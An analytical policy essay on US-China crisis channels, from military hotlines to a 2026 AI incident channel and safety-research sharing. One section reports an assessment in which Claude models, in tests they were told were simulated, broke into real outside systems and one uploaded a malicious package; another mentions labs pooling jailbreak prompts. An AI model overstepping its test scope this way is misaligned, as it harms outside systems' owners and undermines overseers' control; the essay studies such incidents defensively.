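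The link's record since 2008 is poor. In March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea, the Americans called. "No one answered. It just rang," says Kristen Gunness, a former Pentagon adviser, in Setopati's version of the same report. Officials did not speak until about 24 hours later. In 2016, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, and the two militaries appear not to have used the link.

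When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, neither the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the top American general, Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart. Beijing never formally suspended the telephone link, but according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden talks help restore US-China defence dialogues* (2023), it did halt defence policy talks, maritime safety meetings and calls between regional commanders.

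In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin requested a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined, as Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports. China's defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a call.

One call did go well in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that President Donald Trump might start a military crisis before the American election. Milley used the link to assure his counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts, through which the Pentagon had learned of the fear.

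Military contacts recovered after Presidents Xi and Joe Biden met in late 2023. Austin met the new Chinese defence minister in May 2024 and said that commanders' calls would resume within months, Teng and Abbugao (2024) reported. At the Washington summit in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency. (The governments also agreed there to create a separate channel for AI incidents.)

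Officials from the two militaries met on 2 and 3 November and discussed "additional channels" for managing crises, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Two weeks later, the Russian journalist Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the memorandum. This account is second-hand, but it is useful because the delay is usually blamed on Beijing alone. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), covers AI safety and Taiwan but mentions no military memorandum.

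### A regular meeting with a narrow scope

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement has a steadier record than either hotline. The two countries signed it in January 1998, three months before they agreed on the presidential line. It sets up meetings where officers discuss how their ships and aircraft behave near each other. Unlike the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, it set no rules of conduct, but the two militaries added non-binding rules in 2014.

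There are two working group meetings and one larger session each year. At a meeting in Qingdao, the American participants included staff from Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard, who met officers of the Chinese navy and air force (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024). Crews from these organisations encounter each other at sea and in the air, so a complaint about a dangerous pass can reach people who command the pilots.

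In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the agreement as a model. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both gain something from it. The agreement's subject is narrow enough that officers can discuss it without first settling who owns the South China Sea.

Even so, China suspended the meetings in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit. The previous round had taken place in December 2021, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World, and the next did not follow until April 2024. The meetings have continued since then. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that at the latest one, in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, the two sides reviewed how well they had followed the 2014 rules and set an agenda for 2027.

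The meetings' effect at sea is less certain. The agreement was three years old when the aircraft collided near Hainan. American officers still complained about unsafe Chinese manoeuvres at the April 2025 round, according to the US military magazine The Watch. The magazine also quotes the judgement that recent military talks had produced no reliable crisis link. The agreement's clearest achievement is regular meetings between officers who may one day have to explain an accident to each other.

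### Why Beijing does not answer

One of Freeman and McFarland's explanations for China's silences is the way it makes decisions. Information in the Chinese system flows down more easily than up, and junior officials who talk to a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence. Nobody wants to speak until the leadership has agreed on a line, which can take days. This explanation fits 1999 and 2001 well but 2023 badly, because a minister who declines a call and gives a reason is not waiting for instructions.

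Refusing a call can also be a deliberate signal. Chinese strategists have written about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a leader who takes a call too soon may give some of that up. The cancellations of 2022 look like such a signal, since Beijing stopped several dialogues at once and announced it. But silence can be a dangerous way to protest, because the other side may read it as preparation for war. Beijing seems aware of this danger, since it took the call in 2020, when it thought an American attack was possible. This suggests that China refuses calls when it believes the risk of fighting is low. That is somewhat reassuring, but Beijing could misjudge the risk, and hotlines are meant for such misjudgments.

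The third explanation is that Chinese leaders think American forces would take more risks near China's coast if they could count on a hotline to limit the consequences. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, similarly said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that Beijing is wary of any step that might normalise conduct it considers provocative.

Beijing's worry that a hotline would encourage American patrols has some basis. When the maritime talks resumed in 2024, the head of the American delegation said that the United States would continue to operate "wherever international law allows", VOV World reported. But American ships and aircraft kept patrolling after Beijing went silent in 2001, 2009 and 2016, so by withholding the hotline Beijing has given up some protection against accidents without getting the restraint it wanted.

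Chinese scholars add that the Soviet comparison is misleading. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the superpowers were roughly balanced, whereas China is the weaker side and has less freedom to be open. Secrecy about its forces helps China deter a stronger rival, and a frank conversation in a crisis could reveal some of what it keeps secret. This is a reasonable objection to sharing military details, but a less convincing reason for not acknowledging that a message has arrived.

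Nearly all the evidence about specific calls comes from American officials, who know when their calls went unanswered but can only infer why. The explanations are compatible, and different ones probably mattered most in different years.

### Which features go with use

On the Moscow line, duty crews accept and translate whatever arrives, and the leader decides later what to say. The Defense Telephone Link transmits nothing of substance until the other side has agreed to talk, so even listening requires a political decision. Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks whom Freeman and McFarland cite, proposes a text line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without replying. A junior officer could then confirm receipt without committing the government to anything. This would ease the problem of slow decisions and give the other government less to refuse, but it would not persuade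 one that objects to hotlines on principle.

Practice matters too, but a successful test shows only that the equipment works and that someone is there to answer. It does not show that both governments will use the line in a crisis. David Sedney, who negotiated the Defense Telephone Link for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that the Chinese side picked up test calls but was very reluctant to use the line for anything substantive. Pacific Forum likewise found that the two militaries used it regularly for routine business but not in incidents.

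The Moscow line was also set up just after the Cuban crisis, when each government feared that a mistake could destroy it. That fear may explain both the careful design and the prompt replies, so copying the design alone might achieve much less. The 2020 call is consistent with this, since China answered when it was frightened.

For crises that do not frighten Beijing, Freeman and McFarland would rather add quieter channels than rely on the hotline. They suggest a non-political coordinator attached to the National Security Council who would stay on when the president changes, and meetings of retired generals like those that helped in 2020. They also point to the regular talks the two governments began in the 1950s, when neither recognised the other. Both governments kept attending until 1971, although the talks were reportedly little more than structured shouting matches.

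## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. These are events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent response. Either government could use the channel to notify the other promptly of a particular incident. By early December, neither had announced that the channel was working, and each had published little more than a sentence about it.

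### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to them. By their own accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round of talks before the American administration changed.

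The new administration let the dialogue lapse. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue it and found them "far more laissez-faire". Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities that alarmed officials in both governments. Before President Trump visited Beijing that May, a senior American official said the White House wanted a communication channel for AI like those it had in many other areas.

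Karson and Koh collected several loosely connected promises from the Beijing summit. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks. Trump mentioned "guardrails". Reuters reported in July that the talks would take place in September, about four months after the summit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

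During the summer, American AI companies disclosed that some of their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* describes how these incidents reached the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two sides left chip export controls out of the discussion.

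Those talks were part of the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent then said that he and Vice Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a formal mechanism with an emergency hotline. On 24 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun would not confirm this and suggested that a New York Times reporter ask the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026). Both governments announced the agreement two days later.

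### The two governments' texts

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements together. They are similar enough to suggest that officials negotiated the wording, so the differences are worth noting.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agree on its establishment |
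| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and wants American documents to use "super intelligence" instead. The White House said both leaders had agreed to the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept the old one. The difference is probably only in labels, but it could cause trouble if officials ever had to apply the terms strictly, because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and most AI incidents will involve weaker systems.

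The governments also disagree about what the channel should lead to. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day Stan's article appeared, a foreign journalist suggested to Guo that the new mechanism drew more on American thinking than on Chinese. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington. A bilateral channel for emergencies is modest enough to be compatible with both positions.

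### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's Chinese account mentions neither the incident channel nor a session of the AI dialogue. In that account, Trump lists "superintelligence" among several areas where he wants more cooperation, while Xi refers only to artificial intelligence. The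 main AI news Bessent gave afterwards was an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but gives no details of them. It also says the leaders did not discuss exactly what superintelligence means, which suggests that they had not settled rules for it.

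Whether the promised November exchange took place depends on what counts as an exchange. In September, the Korea Times interpreted it as the leaders' own meeting. On that reading, the exchange happened but settled nothing publicly about the channel. Officials may also have met without announcing it, since He Lifeng, who had discussed the hotline with Bessent, was at the Shenzhen meeting. However, China's commerce ministry announced a video meeting of the new US-China Board of Trade on 13 November, so it was willing to publicise working-level talks.

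The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The plan or the meeting could supply the missing details.

### What the governments have not made public

No public statement names the people who would staff the channel or explains what they must do after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Staffing matters because, as the military telephone link shows, calls can go unanswered for a long time when nobody has authority to take them.

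The threshold for sending a notice is just as important. Stan observed that the White House had not defined an incident. The American proposal in September covered incidents that amount to national security threats, but the two governments may disagree about which incidents qualify. If China does not know which events the United States has promised to report, it can't tell whether American silence means nothing happened, something minor happened, or Washington is hiding an attack.

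Bessent has said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Even this would require the two governments to agree on which models belong to which side. If a criminal group in a third country ran a Chinese open-weight model that an American startup had modified, for example, both governments could plausibly say that the model was not theirs.

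Even very light duties after a notice could help. At a minimum, the recipient would acknowledge the message and name someone to answer technical questions. The sender would correct its first account as it learned more, because early reports of computer intrusions are often wrong.

### Two designs for the missing parts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has published two proposals that would fill many of these gaps. In one, Karson and Koh design the channel itself. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model whose accuracy declines over months.

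Their design rests on seven principles:

- Only the United States and China take part, because they lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate.
- The scope stays narrow, and staff keep the line in practice through routine exchanges.
- Messages are voluntary and create no enforceable commitments.
- The channel covers dangers that both countries share, such as accidents, loss of control and theft by third parties. Attacks that one government attributes to the other go elsewhere.
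- Both governments recognise it formally and provide for its renewal and funding.
- Civilian agencies run it, since military contacts are often the first to suffer in a political dispute.
- The governments can widen its scope or membership later.

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead the American side, with CAISI, the government body that tests frontier models, providing technical knowledge. The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear notification line with Moscow, and CAISI has testing agreements with the major labs. An "AI Risk Reduction Center" could have a director from State and a deputy from CAISI.

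China's foreign ministry could be the diplomatic counterpart, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator, as the technical one. Karson and Koh also consider putting the CAC in charge. It oversees safety assessments of models before release, and it is close enough to senior leaders that a warning might reach them without passing through several offices first. The CAC is both a Communist Party and a state body, and they advise that it take part as a state body.

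A three-tier framework would determine when and how the governments use the channel. It draws on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. For instance, the theft of a dangerous model's parameters should prompt an immediate alert, but a lab's general finding about a new attack method need not. Karson and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because the latter suggests a legal duty. They also want a standard form, which the two sides could base on existing classifications such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents.

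The second proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, is for a standing dialogue around the channel. The dialogue would have four functions:

1. Agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. Share information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
3. Set the procedures for notifying each other of an incident.
4. Consult after an incident and review how both sides handled it.

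A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The work would begin in phases. The two designs complement each other because the dialogue can settle definitions in advance that officials would have no time to negotiate in an emergency.

They differ somewhat from what the governments are building. The US Treasury and China's trade negotiators handled the September talks. Both have access to their leaders but no obvious expertise in AI failures. Using them may have been the quickest way to get an agreement, but they would be a poor choice to run the channel, because the people answering an alert need to understand it and these officials would also be negotiating tariffs.

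### The nuclear precedent

The United States and China are already parties to an agreement to notify other countries of accidents, the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Governments adopted it five months after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

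The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The government responsible must tell the affected states "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must also keep a contact point open at all hours.

| Feature | 1986 convention | US-China channel as announced | Karson and Koh's design |
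|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Possible cross-border release that matters for safety | Undefined | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Duty to notify | Binding | Unpublished | Voluntary |
| Contents | Time, place, nature, likely cause and expected course of the accident, with radiation readings | Unpublished | Technical facts, without attribution |
| After the notice | Updates, and prompt answers to an affected state's questions | Unpublished | No enforceable duties |
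| Recipients | Affected states and the IAEA | The other government | Civilian agencies of the other government |

Even this binding duty lets governments choose whether to report the most sensitive cases, accidents with nuclear weapons. A similar split might suit AI. Governments would commit to reporting accidental break-ins across a border and could choose whether to report anything else.

The convention has not ended concealment. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no government admitted to releasing it. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, though Russia denied this.

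Other countries can detect a large release of radiation, so a government that hides one can expect its neighbours to find out. An AI system that breaks into a foreign computer also leaves traces, but they seldom show whether anyone intended it to. Notice of an AI incident is therefore in some respects more valuable to the recipient than notice of a nuclear one, because it may contain facts about the cause that could not be detected from abroad. The same lack of evidence makes a duty to give notice harder to enforce.

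### How a notice would work after an accidental break-in

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

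Suppose the next victim is a Chinese port operator. If the two governments had adopted the IAPS design, the exchange could go like this:

1. The port's engineers find the intrusion, trace it to rented servers in the United States and inform the CAC. Their evidence fits an accident, a criminal gang or an American intelligence operation.
2. The American lab discovers that its test has reached the real internet. It stops the test, preserves the records and calls CAISI.
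3. CAISI checks the records. The State Department then sends Beijing the times of the intrusion, the network addresses and accounts that the model used, a list of any files it left behind and confirmation that the test has ended.
4. A duty officer at the Chinese foreign ministry acknowledges the notice and passes it to the CAC, whose engineers compare it with the port's own logs.
5. The port removes the leftover files. Technical staff in both countries answer each other's questions, and the standing dialogue reviews the case later.

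The comparison in the fourth step makes the message useful. If the listed addresses and times match the port's records, the sender knows exactly what happened and has told the truth about at least that much. The notice is more reassuring if the sender also discloses intrusions that the port had not found, because an attacker would normally keep those secret.

The second step is the weakest. A lab that thinks its test is sealed off has little reason to look for victims outside the test, and if it does find one, it may call its lawyers before it calls the government. The US government would then have no information to send while China was deciding how to respond.

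The threshold for what counts as an incident is another difficulty. Karson and Koh list unintended cross-border effects among the shared dangers the channel should cover. But a break-in that damages nothing might fall outside their definition because it would hardly need a large-scale response, even though it could easily look like an attack. A lower threshold for incidents that reach the other country would solve this.

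### What a notice is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a notice should change the recipient's beliefs. Suppose Chinese officials who have just discovered such an intrusion think there is a 30 percent chance that it is an American attack and a 70 percent chance that it is an accident. They expect Washington to send a notice after 80 percent of accidents, and a false one after 20 percent of attacks to make them look like accidents.

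If a notice arrives, the probability of an attack becomes:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 10%

If none arrives, it becomes:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

In a hypothetical set of 100 such intrusions, 30 are attacks and 70 are accidents. Washington sends 62 notices, 56 after accidents and 6 after attacks. It stays silent in the other 38 cases, 24 of which are attacks.

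The result depends on the difference between the two rates. If attackers sent notices after 80 percent of attacks as well, the probability of an attack would remain at 30 percent whether or not a notice arrived. Checkable details make a false notice harder to write. If they cut the rate of notices after attacks from 20 to 5 percent, a notice would lower the probability of an attack to about 3 percent.

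A government that sets up a channel but uses it carelessly can also make its own accidents look more hostile. In 14 of the 100 cases in the calculation, the intrusion is an accident but no notice comes, perhaps because the lab has not noticed it or has not told anyone. Chinese officials then put the chance of an attack at 63 percent, compared with 30 percent if there were no channel.

### Objections

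Karson and Koh expect American critics to worry that Beijing would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier mechanisms. They reply that neither government will use the channel as leverage if both are about equally afraid of an AI accident, and they see signs of such fear in both countries. After the release of Mythos, the Trump administration issued an executive order to strengthen oversight of frontier models. Xi has repeatedly called for monitoring and early warning systems, and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

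Shared fear is a good reason to create a channel, but it may not be enough to keep the channel open. China suspended the maritime safety talks in 2022 even though accidents at sea threatened its own crews too. The link with trade adds another risk. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and either government might threaten to suspend the AI talks to win concessions on tariffs. It helps that the two sides kept chip controls out of the September discussion.

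Some in China also distrust American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators argued before the Washington summit that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected the administration to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. If Chinese leaders share that view, they may treat American warnings as attempts to slow China down.

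A second worry is that an attacker could send a false notice to buy time. Regular use of the channel offers some protection, because both sides learn what an honest notice looks like, and a government caught lying risks having its later notices ignored. That risk deters small deceptions better than large ones, since a government planning a decisive cyberattack might sacrifice the channel's credibility for a few hours of confusion. Recipients should therefore keep defending their systems while they check a notice.

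Notices can also expose weaknesses. A rival that receives a warning about an escaped test learns what the model can do and how the lab failed to contain it. This matters little in the port case, because the victim's logs already contain much of the same information. Theft is a harder case, because if Washington told Beijing that criminals had stolen the parameters of an American frontier model, China could protect itself, but its intelligence services would also learn that the model was available to anyone who found the thieves. Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel, so a government could withhold such a notice. This makes the channel easier to join but less dependable in one of the cases that concern them most.

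The last practical objection is that neither country has good incident reporting at home, and a government can't pass on what companies have not told it. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Both deadlines would be much too long for the port case. In the Bayes example, if poor reporting meant only 40 percent of accidents led to a notice, a notice would lower the probability of an attack to about 18 percent instead of 10.

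Karson and Koh accept that incident reporting is immature but would start setting up the channel now, because AI is advancing quickly and a channel takes time to establish. They are right that the governments can do this while reporting improves. But the governments should be open about how few incidents they will know about at first, so that neither misinterprets the other's silence.

Some officials doubt the value of dialogue in general. Kratsios worries that it could lead to international control of AI, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, also expects limited results but told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and monitoring incidents would be an important start. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said Chinese officials are concerned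 about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

Negotiators of an incident channel have to agree on a definition of an AI incident, a form for reporting one and the names of the people who will respond. They can do that without settling who should lead in AI. The Geneva talks give sceptics some support, since a day of mutual complaint produced no results, but the negotiators there had no specific task.

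## Sharing information on risks and safety research

Information sharing is the routine exchange of knowledge about risks and safety, outside emergencies. When a lab's test escapes onto the real internet, an urgent notice helps the victim work out what happened. A short account of the configuration error, sent to other labs a few weeks later, could stop them from making the same mistake, and is useful even to labs that have never had an accident.

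### How sharing differs from reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says people often treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them by timing, direction and purpose.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
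|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously | After an event that meets set criteria | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who sends to whom | All participants, to each other | Usually a company, to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| What goes in | Findings, threat intelligence, lessons learned | The facts of one event | Staff, technical help, prepared procedures |
| What comes out | Other participants' findings | Official knowledge of what is going wrong | Containment, repair and recovery |

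The forum warns against letting these functions interfere with each other. Companies will share less if they have to file a formal report about each finding they share. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine safety-critical American industries and finds the same tension. Few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine don't report incidents.

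Labs would fear punishment more if they were sharing information with a rival country. If a Chinese lab told Americans that its model had become good at finding software flaws, the US government could use that information to justify sanctions. Chinese labs have had good reason to expect this since September 2026, when three US agencies accused six Chinese developers by name.

The forum's members share information under an agreement they signed in March 2025. The first participants were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company shares what it knows about weaknesses in models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In return, it learns what its competitors have found. It may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards.

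According to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They have used the pooled material to write guidance and build test data for prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. The forum reports concrete safety improvements at member companies but gives too little detail for outsiders to judge how large the improvements are.

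The forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers, but the limits on use would be hard to extend to China. Companies in one country can enforce a contract in court, whereas nobody can force a rival government to use a collection of jailbreaks only for defence. This is another example of Fearon's commitment problem. Rival governments can therefore safely exchange less than competing companies can, and mostly information that would do little harm if the recipient broke the rules.

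### The precedent of nuclear locks

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues use this as an example of a leading country sharing technology out of self-interest. A Soviet weapon fired by a rogue officer could have killed Americans, so better Soviet locks made Americans safer, even if Moscow shared nothing in return.

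This was possible because both governments could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared this case with later American attempts, some unsuccessful, to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ding found that sharing more complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets.

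Some AI safety knowledge is as simple as the early locks. For example, advice to check that a sealed test environment can't reach the internet can be given in one sentence and reveals almost nothing about the model being tested. Monitoring software built around one company's model is more like the complex nuclear technology, because engineers elsewhere might need to know a lot about that model to adapt the software.

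### Which research rivals can share most safely

Bucknall and colleagues wanted a more systematic answer. Existing rules tell academics to check a foreign partner's identity and military links, but say little about the risks of particular kinds of AI research. In April 2025 they identified four:

- The work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It may help the rival more than it helps the country that shares.
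- It may expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, researchers who model how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure need to know that infrastructure in detail.
- It may give a partner the chance to plant a hidden flaw or misuse shared resources.

They then rated four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful action |
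|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification methods are ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. Working on them jointly carries relatively little risk because they mostly confirm something that the other side has already stated. Knowing how to prove how many chip-hours went into a training run doesn't help anyone train a better model. The remaining risks come from the hardware, which engineers may have to understand in depth, and from sabotage, because a partner could build in a hidden way to fake compliance. Bucknall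 and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Joint work can also build trust, since each government is more likely to trust a checking method that its engineers helped to build.

Protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, are the safest to share because they record what both sides already know. The two countries could agree, for instance, on what counts as an AI incident or what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. They could also agree on how well a lab should protect its model's parameters without describing any lab's actual defences. Countries have long agreed on similar standards for cryptographic equipment through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

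The danger with protocols is more political than technical, because governments and companies often use standards to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception, but they mention that Chinese organisations promoted standards from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which China then applied to foreign companies in its market.

Infrastructure is less suitable for cooperation because the same computers can run a safety experiment or train a harmful model. Evaluations can require expert knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, and joint testing also raises problems of access to models and results.

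These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements, and the comparison deliberately leaves out how much good each kind of cooperation would do. That omission matters most for protocols, which are safe largely because they involve sharing so little new knowledge. Two governments that chose only the safest work could end up with little more than well-drafted documents. Verification research seems a better choice because, although slightly riskier, it could produce tools that the two governments would need for any later agreement on AI.

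### When safety research makes models stronger

The main objection to sharing safety research is that some of it also improves capabilities. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. Researchers value it as a way to make models behave as people want, but it also makes models more useful. A lab that had shared this method with a rival as safety research would have given away one of the more valuable techniques in the field.

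Testing methods can have the same effect. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators have to find ways to improve its performance. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks. According to Bucknall and colleagues, some reasoning models now have this instruction built into their system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give them. A good test of a dangerous skill can also help someone trying to develop that skill, because it shows whether they are making progress.

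But a lot of safety work doesn't make models more capable. A watermark that identifies AI-generated pictures doesn't improve the pictures, and a model wouldn't score higher on any test because two governments had agreed on a form for reporting incidents or because its developers had read about another lab's accident. Even for techniques that coax better performance out of existing models, Bucknall and colleagues expect the effect on the global frontier to be minimal compared with that of labs' existing spending on improving their models directly. This is less reassuring to the leading country, which also worries about its rival catching up.

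Even research that improves only safety can help a rival, because it may make a system safe enough to use. A lab might hold back a model that it can't stop from giving advice on weapons, and a borrowed safeguard would let the lab release it. Locks on nuclear weapons could have the same effect, since a government that trusts its locks can put weapons in more places.

Withholding a safeguard buys time if the rival would wait for it before releasing its model, but only makes the model more dangerous for everyone if the rival would release it anyway. Brundage's evidence that American labs shortened their testing under competitive pressure suggests that many developers wouldn't wait for long. The objection is therefore a strong reason to withhold training techniques and methods for drawing out dangerous skills, but a weak reason to withhold procedures, accident reports or basic safeguards.

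### What each government knows to begin with

A government can share only what it knows, and that depends partly on what its companies must report. In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. American states have since begun to add their own:

- **China:** Since August 2023, providers of generative AI that detect illegal content or misuse have had to stop it, fix the problem and promptly inform the authorities. Separate rules from January 2023 require companies offering deepfake services to report illegal or harmful content to the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists both.
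- **European Union:** The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models.
- **United States:** From 1 January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*. An Illinois law with faster reporting than California's takes effect on the same day.

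These rules collect different information. The Chinese duties centre on misuse and illegal content, which in China includes a good deal of political speech. Chinese regulators could receive many reports and still learn little about models that escape their tests. The US federal government would have to obtain California's reports from the state before sharing them with Beijing.

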